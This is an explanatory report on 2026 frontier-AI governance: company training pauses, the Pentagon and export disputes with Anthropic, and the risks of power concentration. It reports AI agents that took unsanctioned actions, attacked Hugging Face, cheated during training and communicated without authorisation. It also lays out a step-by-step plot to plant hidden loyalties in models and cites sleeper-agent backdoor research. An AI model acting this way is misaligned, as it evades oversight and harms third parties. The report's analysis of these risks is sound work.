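OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last. OpenAI found that attempts at elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did unauthorised communication between agents. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating attempts, which can make them more common. This shows that training can strengthen the tendency towards such behaviour, but not that every more capable model will have a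 stronger tendency.

Some evidence comes from tests by the AI Security Institute rather than from the companies. In July 2026 the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. This is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use, because tests are meant to provoke failures and the result depends on the tasks, the access that testers give an agent and the safeguards they leave in place. The result does show that unsanctioned actions are not confined to one company's mistakes in one week.

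The danger could grow even if agents exceeded their instructions no more often than they do now. An agent that does so in 8% of runs does little harm if it cannot break into other systems, but a great deal if it can break into most of those it tries. Better monitoring can offset this, as the quicker notice to New South Wales suggests. But monitoring has to improve as fast as the models do, and OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to match its own soon. Some of those developers will have much smaller security teams.

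### The companies' pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and delayed some of its training. It announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

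OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

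Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, was different because no incident had prompted it. The company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

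Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The delay gives staff time to look for problems before a model can influence its successors, but two weeks may not be enough. OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise what its agents were doing, though it monitored them less closely then than it does now.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", and Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement. He considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he puts their lead over China at six to twelve months. On his figures, the delay gives up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

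These pauses show that a frontier developer can slow down without a government order. They also leave the company to decide when it has done enough. A company that regretted pausing could resume early, and a competitor that kept going could gain from the pause.

### Would a less hurried developer have avoided this?

Martin says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer to slow down but fears the others would take advantage. He adds that investors also press them not to slow down. Some of OpenAI's choices fit this account. Its staff let the tests continue after the June alert, and the company restarted them in July before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A developer without competitors could have waited more easily. Still, there is no direct evidence that competition caused either decision, and an engineer at a monopoly might also have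 dismissed a puzzling alert.

There is a good case that any developer would have had failures of this kind. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies Charles Perrow's argument about complex technologies, such as infrastructure, to AI agents. Perrow argued that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that if the parts are also tightly connected, the trouble spreads before operators understand it. He concluded that some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such "normal" accidents because they act quickly inside systems that are already complex.

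The Hugging Face attack fits Perrow's description well. A store of software packages came to be used as a message board, and separate tests turned into a joint effort. Some people had seen the message board, but they were not the ones repairing the system. More developers would mean more tests of this kind, often with fewer staff to watch them.

A state laboratory would have to run such tests too, with the same risk of escape. It might face less pressure from investors, though perhaps more from a foreign rival. It would also have stronger reasons to keep an escape secret, and a foreign government that traced the break-in to a state laboratory would be less likely to believe it was an accident.

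Competition therefore probably explains how long the failures lasted better than it explains why they began. Any developer can end up training agents that pursue a goal by unauthorised means, but one with more time could have stopped the tests in June and investigated the alert, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

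## Can a state rely on AI that others can withdraw?

Governments have begun to use frontier AI for defence, and in 2026 two disputes over Anthropic's models showed how they could lose access to it. First, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use a model for everything it wanted. Then the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, and users everywhere lost access to two of the most capable models for more than two weeks. Other countries depend on the American government as well as on the companies that supply the American military.

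### The limits Anthropic wanted

The US military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks about future uses collapsed the following winter. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

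The two limits have different justifications. Dario Amodei argued that today's models lack the judgement of trained troops, but he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Better models could remove his objection to these weapons, but not the objection to mass surveillance, because they would make such surveillance easier.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained on CNBC in March 2026 that the department was "dependent on this one provider", which he said wanted to insert its own policy preferences mid-operation (Reason, *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*). In November he said that Anthropic's terms of service also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That list is much longer than the two limits Anthropic has defended in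 public. A ban on weapons development would prevent defence contractors from using Claude for much of their work.

### The designations and the lawsuits

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. They ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

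The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the statutes differ.

| | Title 10 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
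| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful, permanent injunction | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Early December 2026 | blocked | in force |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco described the government's actions against Anthropic as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August, she found that the Title 10 statute requires a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have, and that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

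The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic to Anthropic and refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, MeriTalk reports. By then the military was using Claude in the war with Iran, although its talks with Anthropic had already collapsed.

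Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the FASCSA designation in September. They held that the statute does not require malice and that the Pentagon only had to reach a reasonable conclusion. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they accepted evidence of two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

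The evidence was fairly thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also decided that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure before acting, but that this had done no harm.

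The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, although the basic facts were the same. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court found no connection between those statements and the FASCSA designation, which it attributed to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Both rulings stand because they concern separate designations.

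On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

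For now, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from its contracts, but they do not have to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities. But in May he had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, so officials were still interested in the company's best work after the blacklisting.

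### Should a supplier limit what an army does?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but objects to a supplier selling the military something its missions depend on and then keeping control over lawful uses of it. Unlike a president who misuses a weapon, Anthropic's chief executive cannot be voted out. A commander also needs to know before an operation starts whether the software will work.

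That last concern is stronger for refusals a model has learned than for limits in a contract, because lawyers can argue about a contract after an operation, but a model may refuse a request during it. Changing suppliers would only partly help, since all the leading American developers train their models to refuse some requests.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. A supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails, and the military is safer if the supplier can say so without risking its other business. If companies expect punishment for refusing a use, some may not voice their doubts and others may avoid military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Reason it was "completely absurd" to try to destroy such an innovative company when the administration's plan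 called for American dominance in AI.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" does not settle the disagreement over surveillance, because Anthropic's limit matters when the law allows something the company finds unacceptable, or when the company and the government disagree about what the law allows. In both cases, the Pentagon's wording leaves the decision to the government.

The Pentagon has a good case for keeping Claude out of its operations if it cannot accept Anthropic's terms, but a poor one for forbidding a contractor to use Claude even in its civilian accounts department. The result in court is close to this for now, since the surviving designation covers only Pentagon work. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply more widely. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the statute against any American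 supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

### The Pentagon found another supplier

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, although Sam Altman had said in February that he thought his company shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Reason, the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and forbids use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Altman said both uses were still prohibited, but the Pentagon writes its own policy and can relax that part of the restriction without asking OpenAI.

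The Pentagon therefore did depend on one provider, but only temporarily. It set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, about seven months after the first order. That is a long time to depend on a supplier it had publicly called a risk, especially in a war, but replacing a fighter aircraft takes years. In a June memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

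More suppliers would reduce this dependence further, because the Pentagon could replace a supplier faster and at least one would probably accept its terms. But it would also be harder for any company to restrain the government by refusing those terms, which is a drawback if Anthropic was right about surveillance.

### What the Commerce Department ordered in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere. "Foreign person" included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff.

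Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, including American customers who could lawfully have kept using them, because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor, already known flaws that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

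Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how serious the flaw was. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so some suspected that the order was more about the Pentagon dispute than the flaw. But the evidence does not show that Commerce acted for that reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official as saying that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

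On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had promised, among other things, to actively look for security risks and deal with them.

### Is using a model abroad an export?

Until June the American government had applied its AI export controls mainly to chips. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The June letter went further by covering access to a model whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

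Commerce cited its powers to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and to require a licence for items that might end up with foreign military intelligence. The second power applies only to certain countries, including China and Russia, so it does not obviously justify a ban that covers a Canadian lawyer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but no precedent for a worldwide ban on every foreign person.

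It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that remote access to software generally was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power. Commerce could argue that answers should count because a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on them, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat releasing the version of a program that runs on a computer to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

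Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, so a court might have upheld part of the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Even if the order was unlawful, a foreign hospital or bank could not have counted on a court to restore its access in time.

### What foreign users lost

*Sovereign by necessity*, a draft by two University of Surrey researchers that has not been peer reviewed, reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or any contractual remedy, and that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Customers who reached the models through big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European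 affairs, says the order hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first, while their foreign counterparts had to wait. The immediate harm was probably modest. The models had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them, and older Claude models and competitors' products still worked. Woodward and Rogoyski cite no attack that succeeded because of the withdrawal. The same order would do more damage in a few years if power companies and hospitals had built their defences around a single model.

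### How this could expose critical infrastructure

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that defenders will increasingly need frontier AI to find and repair flaws, but that the government of a developer's home country can cut off foreign defenders' access within days. They also argue that attackers will have capable models anyway. A country that depends on foreign AI could then face AI-assisted attacks without equally good tools to stop them.

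Good evidence supports the claim about attackers. In 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though it got into only a few targets and sometimes invented results. The hackers used ordinary commercial accounts, so a ban based on nationality might not have stopped them.

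It is less certain that defenders need frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and that spending on fixing these almost certainly buys more protection today than training a model. Much defensive work, including sorting logs and reviewing code, also does not need the best model.

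Their argument also applies less to some attackers than to others. A criminal gang using an open-weight model has no better AI than a hospital using the same model, though the gang needs to find only one way into the hospital's systems. A country cut off from the frontier should therefore worry most about hostile states with their own frontier developers and groups skilled enough to get around a closed model's safeguards.

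Both authors expect governments to use such orders again, even though June's lasted only 18 days. Another restriction is fairly likely, because two American administrations have now claimed the power to decide which foreigners may have advanced models. Biden's rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave preferential access to 18 close allies. June's brief order alone is little evidence of how long the next restriction would last or whether it would spare allies.

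### Could a country build its own model?

A country could solve the problem by building its own frontier model, but very few can afford one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and that these costs have multiplied by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, depending on the period measured. If that continued, a country that paid $1 billion to match the frontier in 2027 would need roughly $6–12 billion to match it again in 2029. Cost growth may slow as developers run short of electricity and money, but a latecomer would also need experienced researchers, who are scarce.

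Europe was similarly dependent on the American GPS system. It built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny the GPS signal in a crisis, even though the two had been allies for decades. A frontier model, however, can fall behind within months, whereas a navigation satellite stays useful for years.

A national programme may also leave much of a state's dependence in place. About 70% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and had to accept limits on cooperation with China. Smaller national models are much cheaper, because adapting an open-weight model costs a few million dollars. They can serve languages that large companies neglect, but they do not replace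 frontier models.

### Keeping a copy at home

Open-weight models are a better fallback, because no government can switch off a copy that someone else already has and can run. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested one of the best, the Chinese model Kimi K3. It completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 recent software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

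These tests measured the ability to attack, but defenders also need to find flaws before they can repair them. A defender who had to fall back on Kimi K3 would lose considerable ability on the hardest tasks and much less on routine ones. Hugging Face fell back on an open-weight model after the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

Future open-weight models may not be available. China could stop its companies from publishing their best work, and in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights rather than rely on a website to supply them in a crisis. Countries also need hardware to run the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. A system for a small country's government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions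 and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Stockpiled weights also become outdated. A copy from July 2026 would still sort logs in 2028, but it might miss flaws that a newer model could find easily. It is most useful in an interruption of weeks or months, when it gives a government time to negotiate or find another supplier. Staff at places such as hospitals need to practise switching to it beforehand, because they cannot learn to run a new system during an attack.

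### Several suppliers under one government

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce frontier AI, with an open-weight model as a fallback. Even a second American supplier would have helped in June, because the order applied only to Anthropic. But on 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released its new models to only a small group of partners at the government's request. A foreign customer who had switched to that developer would still have had to wait for them.

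Having more American suppliers would protect the Pentagon much more than a foreign customer such as a hospital in Lyon, because the American government could order all of them to cut off the hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year each company has a 10% chance of cutting off a given customer for its own reasons, and there is a 5% chance that the government orders all of them to cut off foreign customers. With one supplier, the hospital has a 14.5% chance of losing access. With three, its chance of losing all of them falls to about 5.1%, and with ten it is still about 5%. The Pentagon does not face the risk of a government order, so three suppliers would reduce its chance from 10% to 0.1%. These calculations assume that the companies act independently, which they may not.

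State ownership would not help the hospital either. The hospital would still depend on the American government, and there would no longer be a company in between that loses money by cutting it off. Foreign customers provide a growing share of the American developers' revenue, which gives the companies a reason to resist orders to cut those customers off, though it did not prevent the order in June.

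Using a Chinese supplier would reduce a state's dependence on the United States but make it dependent on China. A government might reasonably refuse to send details of its power grid to a service that a Chinese company operates. It can avoid most of that problem by running a Chinese open-weight model on computers in its own country, but it still has to check the model for hidden faults and might annoy the United States.

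Governments can also bargain for access. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance and exemptions for allies. The United States might break such a promise in a real emergency, but a country is in a stronger position if the United States needs something from it too. The Netherlands has ASML, the leading maker of the machines that produce advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of those chips. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer and would have to negotiate as a group.

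## Could a company become too powerful for a state to check?

A government that depends on a foreign supplier can still bargain, because the supplier wants its money or its goodwill. Some researchers fear a more extreme case, where the people who run an AI company no longer need anything a government can withhold and could even overthrow the government. No existing AI system could give them that power. The dispute is over what would have to change before one could, and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

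### Rulers have always needed other people

Governments and armies depend on soldiers, clerks, engineers and many others, who can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and he gave up after four days. Refusal can also help a coup, as it did when the regular army declined to fight Kapp's rebels. But the possibility of refusal has made power hard to seize or keep without broad support.

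If AI did the jobs of soldiers and workers, their ability to disobey or strike would be a weaker check on power. A force of autonomous drones has no conscripts who might disobey, and a strike achieves little if machines can run the power stations. This change could also happen gradually, without anyone plotting it. Grey and Segerie class power concentration among the risks that arise from how society adopts AI, with no single person or group to blame.

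However, this mechanism would work only if AI replaced people in nearly every important post, including maintaining the machines. If a coup still needed 500 technicians, any of them could refuse to help or could warn somebody.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI. They are concerned with any small group, which could include heads of state and military officials as well as company executives.

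One way to seize power is to deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to a single person. This requires AI that can replace soldiers or officials, an institution willing to use it on a large scale, and no effective rule that the systems must refuse illegal orders. Davidson and his co-authors expect rivalry between states to push armies into adopting such systems before the safeguards are ready. A head of state is best placed to use them this way, because he already has some right to demand obedience. A chief executive could fill his own company with loyal AI, but that alone would not give him an army.

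Hidden loyalties suit a company insider better. The plot would run roughly as follows:

1. A chief executive replaces the employees who might notice with AI systems that obey him.
2. He has those systems train the next model to appear law-abiding while secretly serving him.
3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. Armed forces and government agencies buy systems based on these models.
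5. The systems act together when he needs them.

For this to work, the loyalty has to survive later training and escape every inspection, and the state has to give the compromised systems control of real force. Some evidence suggests that a loyalty could survive training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Inspection may be more likely to catch a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams examine a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, and the team that could only question the model did not. A chief executive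 would presumably hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid this aim, but the result suggests that a government inspector needs much more access than a customer has.

The remaining way is exclusive access to far superior AI. A few people would use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political takeover. They would not need to defeat a whole army, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the fight. Taking power this way requires a very large lead over everyone else, including the state, and enough time to use it before others catch up. Davidson and his co-authors think a company could gain such a lead once AI does AI research better than people do. Its leaders could then keep the best models for themselves, perhaps by citing security.

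Part of this has already happened on a small scale. For several weeks in early 2026, only Anthropic and its chosen partners had access to Mythos Preview. That access gave them far less power than they would need to hold a capital city. Anthropic also briefed officials first, which a company planning a coup would be unlikely to do.

### What happens before a model goes on sale

Secrecy matters to all three plots because a state can use its police and courts only against something it knows about. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examined the problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, the use of a model only within the company that developed it. Companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. If a company uses them for AI research, each model can speed up work on the next, and the company can pull further ahead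 of everyone else without a product launch to reveal it. Apollo Research warns that a small group could accumulate power this way undetected and, in the worst case, use it for a coup.

Suppose a company shows outsiders each model six months after its own staff begin to use it. At today's pace of research, outsiders would be six months behind. If AI made research four times as fast, the same delay would leave them behind by as much progress as now takes two years. Nobody has shown a speed-up of that size. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, but experiments also take chips and time, so research may not have sped up as much.

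Many researchers expect companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ten expected this and four expected a public release. One thought that a company would sell cheaper models trained on the answers of a stronger one that it never released. Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting. The sample is small, but the interviewees know the field.

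By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'* attributes this to Axios, which cited more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with internal discussions but did not measure the difference. These sources were mainly worried about controlling the models, and one remedy under discussion was to keep the most advanced future models for in-house use only, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*.

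Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but it would also make private power harder to check, because only the company's own staff would have the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often test "helpful-only" models, which lack the restrictions on public versions, and that a malicious employee could use one for a large cyberattack.

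### How much the companies disclose

Companies disclose some information about their internal use of AI. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent to monitor and debug the training of new versions of that agent. According to Transformer, the company also disclosed in July that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such disclosures show that internal use is growing fast, but the companies choose which figures to publish, and neither of these disclosures includes information about who controls the models.

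The law requires more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must report.

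Several of the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose would make a plot harder. Each company would report roughly how many employees can use each internal model, how senior those employees are, which uses it forbids, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. A chief executive who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in a model would need changes that no honest expert reviewed. Some of this information could help competitors or encourage them to race, so Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

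Better forms would not solve everything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies unclear rules about whether internal systems are covered, compliance checks that assume a fixed product when internal systems change constantly, and regulators who know far less than the companies. Checks also usually come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares tests before release with crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can do harm while the company is using it privately, and one that is never released may never undergo these tests.

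By May 2026, five American developers had agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess unreleased models, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the agreements are voluntary, and the centre then had no permanent legal standing.

Allied governments have less access to new models than the American government does. In September, Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before launch. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share several newer models with the institute until American officials had tested them.

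### Lobbying is a different kind of power

Technology companies already influence governments lawfully by lobbying, paying for election campaigns and selling services that officials come to need. This can produce bad laws, or no laws, but it works by persuading people who can change their minds or lose the next election. A seizure of power would remove the means of reversing it, and heavy lobbying is not evidence that a coup is near.

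The AI industry has committed substantial sums to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore funding both sides of the regulation debate, though not equally. These sums show what donors hoped to achieve, but not that they changed any vote.

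Government contracts give AI companies less influence than they may appear to. Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each, the same maximum as Anthropic's. Each maximum is less than 0.5 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The contracts also give the government some power over the companies, and Anthropic's did not protect it from being blacklisted by the Pentagon. Anthropic's standing also did not help Collin Burns, a former researcher at the company, keep his post as head of the Commerce Department's testing centre. He lost it after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

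Ordinary lobbying could still make a later plot easier to hide by defeating laws that would reveal how companies use their best models. Not all the companies want such laws defeated, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

### How experts rank the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was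 over the next five years.

| | Result for "power centralization" |
|---|---|
| Average severity, if current practices continue | 3.47 out of 5, fourth of 24 risks |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, if current practices continue | 18% (95% interval 12–25%) |
| The same, with practical and affordable countermeasures | 11% |
| Participants who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5%, second of 24 risks |

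The fourth-place ranking means little by itself because the three risks above it all scored 3.49. The second-place ranking is more informative because every participant could answer that question about all the risks. Only weapons and cyberattacks worried more participants, at 26.8%.

These figures cover more than the risk of a coup by a company. The full category is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which includes ordinary inequality and does not separate companies from governments. Catastrophe could mean authoritarian rule that nobody can remove, more than a million deaths, or $100 billion in financial losses. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that experts take concentrated power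 seriously, but it provides little evidence about which form of it they fear.

### The state still has the police

A sceptic can reply that a state controls the courts, the police, the electricity supply and the armed forces, and can send officers into a company's data centres or have engineers disconnect them. Events in June 2026 support this view. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's export order the same evening. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports. Sam Altman complied, although he said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

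The nearest historical precedent, the East India Company, also suggests that a state can check a powerful company, though less reassuringly. The company ruled much of India with its own army, and Parliament had enough authority over it to transfer its powers to the Crown in 1858, but by then the company had held them for about a century.

This objection is strong today but could weaken. The police and the army can check a company because people serve in them. If they come to rely on AI from the same few developers, a hidden loyalty in that AI could turn them against the state. Governments can preserve the check by keeping people in command of weapons and inspecting the AI they buy, so the outcome depends partly on choices they have yet to make.

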